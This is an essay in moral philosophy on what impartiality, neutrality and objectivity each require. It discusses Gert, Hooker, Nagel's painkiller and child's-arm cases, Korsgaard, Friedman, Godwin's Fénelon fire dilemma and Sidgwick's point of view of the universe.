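# Impartial moral reasoning without a view from nowhere

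## What impartiality, neutrality and objectivity each require

Impartiality means judging and acting without letting it matter who gains and who loses. Most modern moral philosophers think morality requires it, though they disagree about how much it demands. Yet everyone reasons about right and wrong from some position, with particular attachments, limited knowledge and the concepts they happen to have learned. Whether people can be impartial despite this depends a good deal on what impartiality means, and people often confuse it with neutrality and objectivity.

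An examiner marking anonymous history scripts can be impartial without being neutral. She is impartial between the candidates because she would give a script the same mark whoever had written it. If she recognised her nephew's handwriting and added five marks, that would be partiality, which means giving extra weight to particular people or projects because of one's own relation to them. But she is not neutral about what makes a good answer. She gives an argument from evidence a higher mark than a recital of dates because she thinks it is better, and she could not mark at all without some view of this kind.

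Neutrality means taking no side between rival values or rival conceptions of the good (views about what makes a life go well). It is a stronger demand than impartiality between persons. The American political philosopher John Rawls wanted principles of justice that would favour no particular conception of the good, and he asked which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing their place in society or what they valued in life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) reports the philosopher Thomas Nagel's complaint that this device already presupposes a liberal, individualistic view, on which the best one can wish for anybody is to pursue his own path unimpeded. This complaint is about neutrality, because it would stand even if Rawls's choosers were perfectly impartial between persons.

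Objectivity is harder to define. In *Dilemmas of objectivity*, Janack (2002) listed thirteen uses of the word, including value neutrality, impartiality, rationality, scientific method and agreement between observers, and doubted that they share a single underlying virtue. For moral judgement, the useful core seems to be that an objective judgement answers to evidence and reasons that other people can examine, and not merely to what the judge would like to be true. In its most ambitious form, objectivity becomes what Nagel called the view from nowhere, a conception of the world, including oneself, that doesn't rely on any particular position within it. The title of his 1979 lectures, *The Limits of Objectivity*, suggests that he thought objectivity could go only so far.

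Someone can be impartial without being objective, and the reverse is also possible. If the examiner has misremembered the date of a treaty and takes a mark from every candidate who gets it right, she is impartial between them but wrong about their answers. Janack imagines a philosophy journal that openly publishes only men. She argues that it may be plainly sexist without failing in objectivity, because its reviewers never claimed to be impartial, though the beliefs behind the policy may still fail in objectivity. She also describes a professor who gives his favourite students *lower* marks than they deserve, because he knows them well and expects them to work harder as a result. Janack finds it puzzling whether to call this a failure of objectivity, since he seems to be using marks to motivate rather than evaluate. It looks much more clearly like a failure of impartiality, because the mark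 depends on whose work it is.

### Impartial in what respect, and towards whom

The standard analysis of impartiality comes from the moral philosopher Bernard Gert. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's wording, a person is impartial in a respect R with regard to a group G if and only if her actions in that respect are "not influenced at all by which member(s) of G benefit or are harmed". On this view, a person is impartial only in a particular respect and towards a particular group. Gert (2005), in *Impartiality*, describes a teacher who is impartial between her students when grading their exams but favours the boys when calling on them in class.

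Whether someone is impartial depends on the group G as well as the respect in question. Gert imagines two baseball umpires who are both consistent and impartial between the two teams. One enjoys high-scoring games and the other low-scoring ones, so they call some pitches differently, within the accepted readings of the rules. Both are impartial if G is the two teams, but the same calls make them partial if G is pitchers and batters.

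Gert also uses baseball to argue against the common view that impartiality means treating like cases alike. In his example, a disgruntled umpire widens and narrows the strike zone every three innings, without regard to which team benefits. He is a bad umpire because he is inconsistent, but he is still impartial between the teams.

Taken literally, though, the definition implies that the examiner is not impartial. She gives higher marks to candidates who write better answers, so in one sense who benefits does influence her. Brad Hooker raises a version of this objection in *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?* Many good rules specify who should benefit. A firm that rewards productivity, for example, must give more to its productive workers. Hooker proposes that someone applies a rule impartially when she is guided by the distinctions the rule treats as relevant and by no others. A manager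 applying the firm's rule may consider past output but not whom he likes. A vague rule leaves room to cheat. In Hooker's example, Ivan divides rewards "in proportion to contribution" and counts strength above planning. That is a reasonable enough reading of the rule, but he adopts it because he likes strong people more than clever ones. He is therefore not impartial, even though an impartial person might have made each of the same allocations.

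Hooker's amendment seems right, but it makes most of the moral question depend on the choice of R, since R must now include which differences between people may count. Someone can choose R very badly and still be impartial. The encyclopedia's example is a father who tosses a coin to decide which of his two sons gets an heirloom that he has already promised to one of them. The toss is impartial but ignores the promise, which should have decided the matter. A much worse case is a person who believes that the welfare of one race counts for more than that of others, and who applies this belief to everybody, including himself and his friends. He may sincerely think that those he ranks lowest ought to agree with it. Hooker remarks that applying rules this bad impartially may even be worse than applying them partially. For example, an official who bent a racist rule for his neighbours would at least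 protect some people from it.

The group G can also be wrongly chosen, usually by being too small. Suppose the examiner's scripts all come from a school that admits only boys. Covering up the names protects each boy from favouritism towards another boy, but does nothing for the girls who never sat the paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the general difficulty the Inclusion Problem. The full members of a society may treat one another with strict impartiality while denying the vote, or much else, to people they have arbitrarily left out. Hardly anyone now thinks that skin colour bears on basic rights, but it is harder to decide how much weight to give to people not yet born, or to animals.

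Gert describes how widely philosophers have differed over which group matters for morality. Immanuel Kant limited it to moral agents, the beings whom morality binds, which leaves out infants. Jeremy Bentham extended it to every creature that can feel. Most people want something in between. Gert argues that no impartial method can choose the group, because a person can be impartial only towards a group that has already been chosen. He thinks rational people will keep disagreeing about the choice, since each enlargement of the group restricts what moral agents may do, and people can differ over whether that freedom matters more than the welfare of animals.

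Two people who are impartial towards the same group G can still rank death, pain and disability differently, and so disagree about when it is permissible to break a moral rule. Gert points out that if impartiality guaranteed unanimity, every split decision by well-informed and competent judges on the US Supreme Court would prove that at least one of them was biased.

### Reasons that refer to the person who has them

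Impartiality may look like the requirement to act only on reasons that make no mention of oneself. A distinction that Nagel made familiar helps to show why this is too quick. He called a reason agent-neutral if one can state its general form without referring to the person who has it, and agent-relative if one cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates both with a telephone call to a friend. Perhaps I have reason to ring her because the call would make someone happy. The principle behind this reason is agent-neutral:

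*For any person p and any act A: if A will make someone happy, p has reason to promote A.*

That she is my friend is then incidental, and I would have just as much reason to ring a stranger whom the call would please equally. Or perhaps the friendship itself matters, in which case the principle is agent-relative:

*For any person p and any act A: if A will make p's friend happy, p has reason to promote A.*

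The only difference is the second "p" in the condition, which refers back to whoever has the reason.

Agent-relative reasons need not be private or special pleading. The second principle begins "for any person", as the first does, and contains no proper names. It gives a stranger the same kind of reason to ring *her* friends as it gives me to ring mine. The reason can also be assessed publicly, since an outsider can check whether my friend and I are friends and whether the call would please her, and he can argue about whether friendship supplies a reason at all. Although only her friends have this reason to ring her, the truth of his verdict about my reason does not depend on who his own friends are.

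Some philosophers have instead defined agent-relative reasons as those that disappear from view when one looks at things objectively. The encyclopedia's entry rejects this definition, I think correctly, because it would settle by definition a question that needs an argument. Nagel offered such an argument in a 1970 book but later gave it up in response to criticism. Christine Korsgaard dissents more radically. She holds that the distinction is not the best way to explain why values have a claim on us, and that values are intersubjective and depend on the structure of relations between persons. Her account is a serious rival, but it too leaves room for reasons that are tied to a relationship and that other people can still understand and assess.

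### Impartial decisions and impartial rules

A person who acts on an agent-relative reason may act partially and still follow a rule that she can defend impartially. The encyclopedia's entry on impartiality describes a professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee. She cares for her children equally, and more than she cares for other people's. On the committee, she is impartial between the applicants, which means choosing on merit. Merit has nothing to do with how she treats her children, but nobody would ordinarily call her inconsistent.

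Hooker explains why by distinguishing levels. We can ask whether somebody applies a rule impartially, whether equal concern for everyone's good directly guides her everyday decisions, and whether an impartial person would support the rules themselves. The answers can differ. Take the rule that you should prefer your friends and family to strangers when you are giving away your own time or money and the benefits would be about equal. Somebody who follows this rule is partial in her decisions, but she may apply it impartially, expecting others to favour *their* friends and family in the same way. An impartial judge might also approve of the rule, for instance because friendships could not survive without some favouritism and everyone's life is better for having friends.

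Applying rules impartially can also hide partiality in how they were chosen. Hooker imagines Stephan, who campaigns for a code of rules because it will benefit his own group and then applies it to everyone with complete fairness. Someone who saw only how Stephan applied the code would find nothing to object to, even though he was partial in choosing it.

Hooker shows that it is not enough for people to assess rules agent-neutrally, giving no extra weight to benefits for themselves or anyone close to them. Suppose you judge rules chiefly by what they do for songwriters, because you think the best songwriters are the most admirable people alive. You are not a songwriter and do not know any. I do the same for sports stars, with as little personal stake. We are both agent-neutral, but we will almost certainly favour different rules, and neither set will be plausible. The obvious solution is to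 count equal benefits as equally important, whoever receives them. That kind of concern is at the heart of utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare. Yet some philosophers think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Hooker had previously complained that this view fails as a form of impartiality, but in this paper he withdraws the complaint and concedes that no appeal to impartiality can by itself decide which agent-neutral considerations are fundamental.

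### The dilemma about who chooses

Hooker's concession about R and Gert's claim about G make much the same point. Impartiality applies once someone has decided what counts and who is included, and impartiality alone cannot settle all of that. This leaves open who settles the rest, and from what standpoint.

If people choose R and G from the position they happen to occupy, a critic may suspect that their impartiality is partiality in disguise, as Stephan's was, even when they have no idea that they are favouring anyone. The political theorist Seyla Benhabib, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, made this charge against the tradition from Hobbes to Rawls. She argued that its theorists took the experience of one group, white men with property or a profession, as the model of human experience in general. But if R and G have to be chosen from no position at all, impartiality may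 be impossible. Iris Marion Young, quoted in the same entry, held that nobody can adopt an unsituated point of view, because reasoning about a moral question requires caring how it turns out and understanding its substance, which presupposes some social and historical setting.

Both halves of this dilemma are weaker than they look. Janack observes that "bias" can mean either unfair partiality or merely having a perspective. Everyone has a perspective, but unfair partiality can often be corrected, for example by covering the names on exam scripts. So a criterion does not amount to favouritism merely because a person with a history and an education chose it. This shows only that a choice made from a position *might* be fair. Showing that a particular choice is fair requires reasons for this R and this G, preferably reasons that carry some weight with the people who lose by them. It is an open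 question whether such reasons can settle the matter or always rest on a further choice of the same kind. Hooker hopes that impartial, rational and well-informed people would converge on the same rules, but Gert does not expect them to.

We can fairly ask anyone who claims to be impartial what she must treat alike, whom she includes, and who decided those two things. An examiner can answer the first two questions with her mark scheme and list of candidates. For the third, she would have to name an examination board, whose members learned at certain schools to admire a certain kind of essay. Their schooling gives people a reason to check which candidates lose marks under the scheme and to ask the board why they should, though it does not show that the scheme is bad.

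## One dose of painkiller and two injured people: Nagel on detachment

An examination board can stop an examiner from favouring her nephew by covering the names. It can do nothing similar when her own interests conflict with a stranger's, because she always knows which are hers. Nagel thought that she could still correct for her position by stepping back from it in thought, and in his 1979 lectures he tried to work out how far this detachment would take us in ethics. Although he also made the phrase "the view from nowhere" famous, he thought detachment would take us only part of the way.

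### Objectivity as a method

For Nagel, objectivity is first of all a method of understanding. A person starts with a view of some part of the world. She then steps back and forms a new view of the old one and its relation to the world. The old view now counts as an appearance, which the new one may confirm or correct. She can repeat the process as long as she keeps learning from it.

Physics is the great success of this method. People first noticed that their perceptions come from things acting on their bodies. They then saw that the physical properties responsible also have other effects and could exist with nobody there to perceive them, so these properties need not resemble the way things look or feel. Finally they tried to describe the properties in terms that did not depend on human senses. A rational creature with quite different senses could learn the same physics. But such a description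 leaves out how things look and feel to anyone, and those experiences exist too. Nagel concludes that we understand some parts of reality better from a less detached standpoint.

In ethics, stepping back leads to a revised set of values. Suppose I have a headache and want an aspirin. I assume that I have a reason to take one, that other people could recognise the reason, and that I would be making a mistake if I ignored it. When I step back, I ask whether these assumptions still hold when I regard myself as one person among others. I may keep some of my original reasons, reject others as mere appearances, and add some that I had missed. Nagel's only test is to consider the possible principles and ask which is most reasonable, given everything else one is fairly confident of. Logic alone cannot settle the question because, as David Hume remarked, someone could prefer the destruction of the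 whole world to a scratch on his finger without contradicting himself. Nagel agrees, but thinks that such a person would be unreasonable.

Nagel starts by assuming that reasons are general, so that if something gives one person a reason, some form of that reason should apply to anyone in comparable circumstances. He finds this assumption natural but accepts that it might be false. He distinguishes three ways in which general reasons can vary. The first is breadth. "Don't lie" is narrower than "don't hurt others", and there may or may not be a single broadest principle from which all the rest follow. The second is whether the reason is agent-relative or agent-neutral. The third is whether it depends on anyone's interests or desires. The philosopher G. E. Moore thought that beautiful things would be valuable even if nobody existed to enjoy them, but Nagel is unsure about this and leaves it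 aside.

These differences are independent of one another. "Promote happiness" is broad, agent-neutral and dependent on people's interests. "Promote your own happiness" differs only in being agent-relative. A ban on eating pork is narrow, agent-relative and independent of what anyone wants. So the question of whether an apparent reason is objective has many more possible answers than yes and no. In particular, an agent-relative reason can be objective in Nagel's sense.

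### Burns and painkillers

Nagel begins with physical pain because he thinks it is the simplest case. Seen from outside, a pain might not be bad at all, might be bad only for the person who has it, or might simply be bad. If it were not bad at all, we could not say that someone had a reason to keep his hand off a hot stove. If it were bad only for him, he would have a reason to *take* an aspirin for his headache, but there would be no reason for him to *have* the aspirin. Nagel finds that result very peculiar.

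Nagel then imagines a man in hospital with severe burns after a fire, with another victim groaning in the next bed. The man says he can see why his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller, and why his neighbour's pain gives his neighbour a reason to take one. But he can't see why his neighbour's pain should give *him* any reason to want the neighbour to have one. Nagel calls this question crazy. He thinks the man has a reason because the neighbour's pain is just as awful as the man's own.

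Nagel half admits that this is not much of an argument. He finds the claim self-evident, so he has trouble finding anything more certain to support it. But he does explain why pain is a good candidate for an agent-neutral reason. The burnt man's wish for his pain to stop comes with the pain, not from a project or ideal he has adopted, and practically everyone has such a wish without any training. Because his personal values play no part, nothing important seems to be missing when someone else considers the pain without regard to whose it is. Nagel therefore thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who says that the pain matters only to the sufferer. A determined egoist could say so without contradiction, but he would need a reason to believe it, and it is hard to think of one.

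Suppose that you and a stranger are both hurt, that you have one dose of painkiller, and that his pain is much worse than yours. Nagel thinks you should give him the dose because his pain is worse. In Gert's terms, the respect R is the relief of pain, and it should make no difference which member of the group G is you. Nagel assumes that you haven't promised the dose to anybody and that nothing else is at stake. Even so, reasons of this kind can be rather demanding, as he concedes, because the stranger's pain would be just as severe if he were in another country.

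Nagel's reasoning seems to apply to far more than the two people in the example. Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, points out that if pain is bad in itself, the pain of animals that cannot think about reasons must be bad in the same way. A person who accepts Nagel's claim about the burnt man therefore cannot easily limit G to human beings, let alone to the moral agents Kant had in mind. Gert argued that no impartial method could choose the group. Nagel's argument does give a reason to include anyone who can suffer, but that reason comes from what pain is like and not from the idea of impartiality.

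### Whether anything matters from outside

Someone might object that Nagel has not stepped back far enough. If we looked at the universe from outside every life in it, perhaps we would find that nothing mattered, and that things matter only *to* the individuals within it.

Nagel admits that the detached standpoint tempts people to think this. Someone who had only a conception of the world from nowhere would have no way of telling whether anything had value. But people who step back also know how things appear to those who live in the world, themselves included. These appearances are the evidence in ethics, just as perceptions are the evidence in physics. Once we admit them, we have too many values, because they come from every life and threaten to overwhelm our own. On Nagel's account, to say that a burn is bad is only to say that anyone who can look at it objectively has a reason to want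 the pain to stop. We don't have to find in the burn the strange extra property that the philosopher J. L. Mackie thought objective value would require.

This seems a good answer to anybody who claims to have *discovered* that nothing matters, because he has discarded the evidence before looking, but it does not show that the appearances are accurate. John Cottingham, in *Ethical credentials of partiality*, discusses Nagel's later claim that the things we care about still matter when we view them impersonally, and asks whether anything can matter when detached from every particular context. But the hospital example removes very little of the context. Someone who thinks about the man in the next bed still thinks about a man with burns, and leaves out only her own relation to him.

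A more common argument against there being correct moral answers is that people learn their morals from those around them and disagree widely as a result. Nagel is surprised that it convinces anybody. People also learn geometry under social pressure, and they disagree about plain matters of fact when the answer affects their interests, as they once did about whether the earth goes round the sun. Since almost every moral question affects somebody's interests, we should expect much disagreement even if there were correct answers.

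### The Beethoven sonatas

Nagel thinks that most values are unlike the badness of pain. If they were all like it, stepping back would leave us with a single ranking of better and worse states of the world, and impartial people would try to bring about the better ones. But suppose a woman badly wants to learn to play all the Beethoven piano sonatas by heart. Her reason to practise may be as strong as her reason to get rid of a headache. Other people have a reason to want her headache to stop, but little or no reason to care whether she learns the sonatas. She can agree with them and go on practising. Nagel thinks she would have to be deranged to believe that her learning the sonatas mattered impersonally.

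He explains the difference by distinguishing two ways in which a value can depend on a desire. They come to roughly this:

*Everyone has reason to promote the following: that if p wants X, p gets X.*

*If p wants X, then p has reason to pursue X.*

On the first principle, satisfying the desire is a good thing that concerns everybody. On the second, only the person with the desire has a reason to satisfy it. Nagel suggests that the first fits desires that come over us, such as the desire for pain to stop, and that the second fits desires we adopt. An outsider can understand the pianist's ambition and see that it gives her a reason to practise, but he would need to share the ambition to have that reason himself.

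There are two qualifications. Failure is painful, so if she could never learn the sonatas, it would be slightly better, impersonally, if she did not want to. Nagel also thinks everyone has reason to care whether other people have the freedom, health and general opportunities they need to pursue their chosen aims. A stranger may therefore have a reason to want her to be free to lead her own life, even though he has none to want her to play Beethoven. He can be neutral between her ambition and someone else's ambition to breed pigeons and still think that pain is bad.

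Nagel says that his division between desires that come over us and desires we adopt is only rough, and many important desires seem to fall between the two. For example, a woman who was brought up to pray five times a day did not choose her faith as she might have chosen to learn the piano, but her wish to pray depends on her values in a way that the wish to be rid of a headache does not. Whether her employer has a reason to let her stop work to pray may depend on which kind of desire we take hers to be.

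Someone who wanted to do away with the division could say that the pianist has no reason to practise unless the world would be better for it, and that she should get rid of her ambition as soon as possible. Nagel thinks this view is consistent but unmotivated, since nothing supports it except a wish to eliminate perspective from value as far as possible. He worries more that a morality that leaves everyone plenty of room for personal interests may be a disguise for selfishness, and he admits that it is not always easy to tell. He does not say how much of a stranger's pain would outweigh an evening's practice.

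### Twisting a child's arm

Some agent-relative reasons have nothing to do with a person's ambitions. In Nagel's example, you have a car accident on a lonely road, and your passengers are badly injured. You run to an isolated house, where an old woman is looking after her small grandchild. She has no telephone, but she has a car. She doesn't believe your story and, frightened by your desperation, locks herself in the bathroom. You can't find the car keys, but it occurs to you that she might tell you where they are if you twisted the child's arm outside the bathroom door.

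A sore arm is a much smaller evil than leaving your friends without a doctor, so if only results counted, you should obviously twist the child's arm. Nagel thinks it is hard not to see a serious dilemma here, and infers that there must be some special reason against hurting the child. Philosophers call such reasons deontological. They limit what a person may do to others even for a good end, although a sufficiently important end may outweigh them. Nagel is puzzled that they apply with special force to one's own actions. You shouldn't twist the arm to gain a certain benefit, but you might not have to give up an equally large benefit to stop somebody else from twisting a child's arm. You also can't escape the reason by wanting something else, as the pianist can.

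Nagel's explanation depends on the fact that people adjust their actions to achieve what they aim at. If you are hurting the child to make the grandmother talk and he isn't in enough pain, you will have to twist his arm harder or try the other one. When he cries out that it hurts, he is giving you a reason to stop, but his pain is exactly what you are trying to produce. Merely foreseeing a harm is different. Suppose you got the car and drove your friends to hospital over a rough track, knowing that every bump would hurt them. You would be delighted if the track turned out to be smooth, and you would not go looking for bumps. Nagel thinks there is something peculiarly wrong with letting evil guide our actions, because evil by its nature should repel us.

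One can object that you want the pain only as a means and are really guided by the good of saving your friends. Nagel grants that this looks rational if you regard yourself from outside, as someone choosing between two states of the world. But you are also the person with a hand on the child's arm, and from that position you are choosing what to do to him. Sedivy (2009), in *Nagel*, quotes Nagel's later remark that "every choice is two choices". Nagel does not claim to have shown that the second perspective should prevail. He calls the conflict a true dilemma with no natural resolution, and he is not even sure that deontological reasons exist. His account explains well why twisting the arm would feel so terrible, but it gives less support to the conclusion that you shouldn't do it.

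### Over-objectification

The sonatas and the child's arm illustrate the same mistake, which Nagel calls over-objectification: interpreting the objectivity of reasons "in too strong and unitary a way". He compares it to a mistake about physics. Somebody impressed by physical explanation may conclude that nothing is real unless it can be described physically, and so deny the reality of experiences he has every day. Similarly, somebody impressed by the case of the painkiller may conclude that nobody has a reason to do anything unless it would make the world better. This is the central claim of consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Both people have found a method that works for some things and assumed that whatever it leaves out does not exist.

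Nagel therefore denies that the most detached standpoint should automatically settle what we ought to do. He kept to this position in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), where he wanted people to keep trying to be objective while accepting that they cannot discard or objectify every part of their own perspective. He thought they would not always be able to reconcile the objective view with their own. He had not changed his mind by 2023. In a passage from that year, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he grants that everyone's good is equally important from the point of view of the universe, but asks whether this should dominate our practical reasoning, given that each of us has a life to lead.

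Nagel says that our agent-relative values face a severe challenge when we look at our lives from outside, and he expects people's personal aims to change as they take this in, so it would be equally wrong to read him as a defender of ordinary partiality. He only thinks it premature for anyone but a saint or a mystic to give their whole life over to the impersonal standpoint.

A critic could fairly complain that Nagel gives no rule for when to stop stepping back. But his requirement that reasons be general provides some check. If the pianist claims that she may spend her evenings on the sonatas while other people could use her help, she must accept that they may sometimes put their own projects ahead of helping her, or she is simply favouring herself.

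### Korsgaard on sharing reasons

Korsgaard supports her view that values depend on relations between persons with two of Nagel's own cases, personal ambitions and the child's arm.

Korsgaard observes that most people with an ambition do not think its value comes from their happening to want it. Her example is a wish to write a book on Kant's ethics that every ethics class will have to read. Someone with this ambition would not be satisfied if teachers assigned a bad book merely because she had written it. She thinks that *somebody* should write a book good enough to be required reading, and she wants to be that somebody. Only the wish to be the author is hers alone, and it gives her no reason to obstruct a rival who is writing a better book. Korsgaard thinks mountaineers are similar. They can talk about the views from the top and the struggle to overcome fear, and other people can see the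 point. In his lectures Nagel remarks that the reasons for wanting to run twenty-six miles belong to a value system completely alien to him, and that he hopes it will stay that way, but a marathon runner could probably have explained most of those reasons to him.

Nagel can reply that understanding an explanation is not the same as acquiring a reason to help. I may see why a woman wants to climb a mountain and still have no reason to carry her rucksack. Korsgaard partly agrees, since she does not believe we must promote everybody's ambitions. But she thinks that if someone near you needs immediate help with his ambition, respect for him gives you a reason to help. On Nagel's view, you would have a reason mainly because he would otherwise be disappointed. Korsgaard seems closer to the truth. If a pianist asks you to turn her pages, you would normally do it because she asked, without first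 estimating how unhappy a refusal would make her.

Korsgaard's objection about the child is more serious. In *The View from Nowhere*, Nagel says that an ambition such as climbing Kilimanjaro gives a person only an agent-relative reason. If I have such a reason and stay at home, you may think me irrational, but it is none of your business. Korsgaard argues that if my reason not to twist the child's arm were also agent-relative, my twisting it would be none of the child's business. He could notice that I was ignoring a reason of mine, but he would have no grounds for complaint. That is absurd, so she concludes that the two of us must share the reason.

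The argument depends on treating an agent-relative reason as a kind of private property, which Nagel need not do. Calling a reason agent-relative describes its form and leaves open who may complain if I ignore it. If I promise to return your car on Friday, my reason to return it refers to me, because I made the promise, but you can complain if I don't. Nobody can complain in the same way if I don't climb Kilimanjaro. Nagel introduces deontological reasons as stemming from other people's claims not to be maltreated, and Korsgaard herself quotes a passage in which he says that the victim may always object.

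This reply defends his classification better than his explanation. Nagel explains the wrong of twisting the arm mostly in terms of the twister, who aims at something he has reason to avoid because it is bad. Korsgaard gives an example that this explanation does not fit. I might lie to people because I think they will behave badly if they know the truth. I am not aiming at anything bad for them, and may even be trying to protect them, but I wrong them by managing them when I should have let them decide for themselves. She thinks I treat them as mere means, in Kant's phrase, because they could not possibly consent to what I am doing. She also suspects deontological reasons puzzle Nagel only because he assumes that the purpose of morality is to bring things about. If what matters is how people treat one another, persuading a man not to twist a child's arm is very different from tricking him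 into stopping, although the result is the same.

Korsgaard's own view has a drawback, however. She denies that one can add up goods belonging to different people, because my happiness is good for me and yours is good for you, but the sum is not good for anyone. This causes no difficulty with the single dose of painkiller, where you need only compare two pains. But suppose six strangers are in equally severe pain, and you can get painkillers either to one of them or to the other five. Nagel, who thinks pain is simply bad, can easily explain why you should help the five. Korsgaard would have to explain it without saying that five people's pain is worse than one's.

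### Friedman on detachment alone

The philosopher Marilyn Friedman doubts that one person can do what Nagel describes. In *Going Nowhere*, Friedman (1990) expected him to accept that what passes between people matters when they reflect objectively about values, but complained that he had not worked out what this meant for his theory. According to the Feminist Theory Website's summary of her book *What Are Friends For?*, she argues that people cannot in practice take up, on their own, a standpoint from which they disregard their particular needs and concerns. She proposes that we think of impartiality as the absence of relevant biases and pursue it through dialogue with others.

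In the painkiller case, you have to decide whose pain is worse, but you feel your own and only hear about the stranger's. You might sincerely try to ignore which pain is yours and still conclude that yours is worse. The stranger would be better placed to correct you than you are to correct yourself. A similar problem arises when we try to distinguish desires we adopt from desires that come over us, since someone who has never wanted to pray is badly placed to judge how optional that wish is.

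Nagel's best reply is that his method requires a person to try to understand her own needs, and the viewpoint from which they seem so pressing, rather than disregard them. She can correct one bias at a time, much as Friedman recommends. Talking to other people would then be an excellent way to follow the method, which depends on knowing how things appear to them. But the people in a conversation may all have the same bias, and they still have to judge which biases are relevant. Some of those affected, such as a small child or a man in too much pain to speak, cannot take part, so somebody has to consider their position without their help. Friedman's criticism therefore seems to show that nobody should be very confident of having reached an impartial view alone, but not that there is no such view to reach. The economist Amartya Sen went further and questioned whether objectivity requires detachment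 from one's position.

### Dividing the labour with institutions

If the pianist had to respond in person to every pain in the world, she would never play the piano. In 1979, Nagel suggested giving much of the responsibility for agent-neutral values to impersonal institutions such as the state. For example, if a public health service gets painkillers to strangers and she pays her share through taxes, she can then practise with a reasonably clear conscience. He describes well-designed institutions as a buffer that protects personal life and impersonal good from each other's claims. He also thinks politics should be more agent-neutral than private life, though it must still leave room for people to have different values.

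Nagel developed the idea in *Equality and Partiality* (1991). As Sedivy explains, he argues there that the conflict between the individual and society is also a conflict within each person, who can see things both from her own point of view and from everyone's. We should therefore ask what we could all agree to do, given that our motives are partly personal, as well as what would be best impersonally. On this view, political institutions are legitimate only if everybody could support them. The support that counts is that of people as they would be under good institutions, which would change some of their motives. Someone who regularly acts impartially as a voter, taxpayer or judge may come to find it natural, and be freer to follow her own concerns the rest of the time.

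Sedivy also reports Nagel's more controversial claim that impartiality in itself favours the worse off. Nagel thinks we should give poor people some priority even apart from the common argument that a given sum of money usually does them more good. He asks us to imagine each person's life as if it were the only one we had, and then to compare people's situations two at a time, without adding up benefits across a whole population. This is close to how we compared the two injured people, and it gives priority to whoever is worse off in a comparison, however many others are worse off still.

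The painkiller case does not prove as much as Nagel wants. The person in worse pain also stands to gain more from the dose, so the case cannot show that we should favour him when he would gain *less*. Hooker conceded that impartiality cannot by itself decide between giving priority to the worse off and giving equal weight to equal benefits. In *The Foundations of Impartiality*, Nagel (1988) had argued against R. M. Hare that some moral disagreements are about how to interpret impartiality. Nagel's egalitarianism looks like one side of such a disagreement, so he needs separate reasons for it.

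Nagel was also pessimistic about getting everyone to agree. He pointed out that people once reformed their motives on a large scale, when they abolished slavery, and that the new arrangements helped create support for themselves. But he thought that in a world as unequal as ours, any standard of conduct would either demand too much of people's personal lives or do too little for those in need. Sedivy quotes his comparison of keeping the last éclair with keeping the last life-jacket. Most of us would forgive a stranger for taking the éclair. Nagel thought severe inequality makes ordinary spending on oneself more like taking the life-jacket, and he could not describe the institutions that would fix this.

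## Fénelon in the fire: whether utilitarianism is a neutral standpoint

Nagel thought that judging every action by its results takes detachment too far. In *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793), the English philosopher and novelist William Godwin had argued that justice requires us to judge actions this way. He imagined a fire at the palace of François Fénelon, the archbishop of Cambrai, who has just conceived *Telemachus*, a book that will make thousands of readers wiser and better. Fénelon and his chambermaid are inside, and you can save only one of them. Godwin thought you should save Fénelon, even if the chambermaid is your mother.

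In the revised text, available online as Anarchy Archives' *Of Justice*, the chambermaid has become a valet and the mother a father or brother, but the verdict is the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* attributes to Godwin a strong form of first-order impartiality, which applies to each decision and not only to the choice of rules. Utilitarians have often claimed that their theory is neutral and that anyone who saves the chambermaid is taking a side. If they are right, utilitarianism would be what remains once people set aside their own positions, and not merely one moral view among others.

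### What the word "my" adds

Godwin gives two reasons for preferring Fénelon. The archbishop has higher faculties and so is capable of a more refined happiness, and his book will do a great deal of good. Neither reason depends on who is related to whom. Godwin asks what "magic" there is "in the pronoun 'my'" that could change the answer. He also thinks the servant should have chosen to die in Fénelon's place.

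Godwin rejects the obvious objection that you owe your mother something for bearing you and bringing you up. He answers that she probably felt no particular benevolence towards you when she took on the task. In any case, he thinks kindness earns esteem because it is evidence of a good character, and her character would be just as good if she had been kind to somebody else's child. He adds that two people cannot both be right to prefer their own benefactors, since one benefactor cannot be both better and worse than the other.

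That last argument would work if preferring your mother meant believing she was a better person than mine. But you can rescue her because she is your mother, without comparing her merits with anyone else's. The principle that each person has a special reason to save his own mother is agent-relative, so two people can act on it without contradicting each other. Godwin is right that a pronoun has no moral force, but this one refers to a relationship, and he needs to show that the relationship doesn't matter. He nearly settles this by definition when he describes justice as impartial treatment that depends only on the properties of the receiver and the capacity of the giver.

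Godwin conceded that people should ordinarily provide for their own families before strangers, because somebody has to look after each person, though a more urgent need could override this. In the later text, he added that you will often have to favour your benefactor because you have better evidence of his worth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin (1756–1836)* reports that he eventually counted inattention to feeling and private affections among the errors of his first edition.

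Godwin's impartiality also doesn't treat all lives as equally valuable. Cottingham makes this point with Gerard, a talentless drunk whose ambition is to spend a good night kicking people's heads in. He asks why an impartial spectator, looking down on the planet to promote human welfare, should value Gerard's life as much as a brilliant scientist's. Later utilitarians have a partial answer, because they count equal *benefits* equally, so a headache of Gerard's is as bad as an equally severe one of the scientist's. But they too would let Gerard die in the fire if saving the scientist would do more good.

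### The point of view of the universe

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick offered a more careful argument for impartial benevolence in *The Methods of Ethics*. He looked for principles that anybody could see to be true on reflection. One was that it cannot be right for A to treat B in a way in which it would be wrong for B to treat A, merely because they are different people. Sidgwick saw that this principle was not enough. It puts the burden of proof on anyone who treats others in a way he would complain of being treated, but it doesn't determine which rules people should apply impartially.

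He therefore added a claim about parts and wholes. A sensible person who considers her own good on the whole may prefer a present good to a later one because it is more certain, but not simply because it comes sooner. Sidgwick thought we arrive at the idea of universal good in the same way, by comparing and combining the goods of different individuals. One individual's good then matters no more than anyone else's from "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". Since a rational being should aim at good generally and not at one part of it, he concluded that each of us must regard another person's good as much as our own, except where it is smaller or harder to know or achieve.

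Sidgwick's argument makes a strong case for neutrality because it assumes so little. He was a hedonist, but the argument does not depend on pleasure being the only good. He also thought that people usually do most good by looking after a small number of others, mainly those close to them, so he did not conclude that a mother should spread her attention evenly over the human race.

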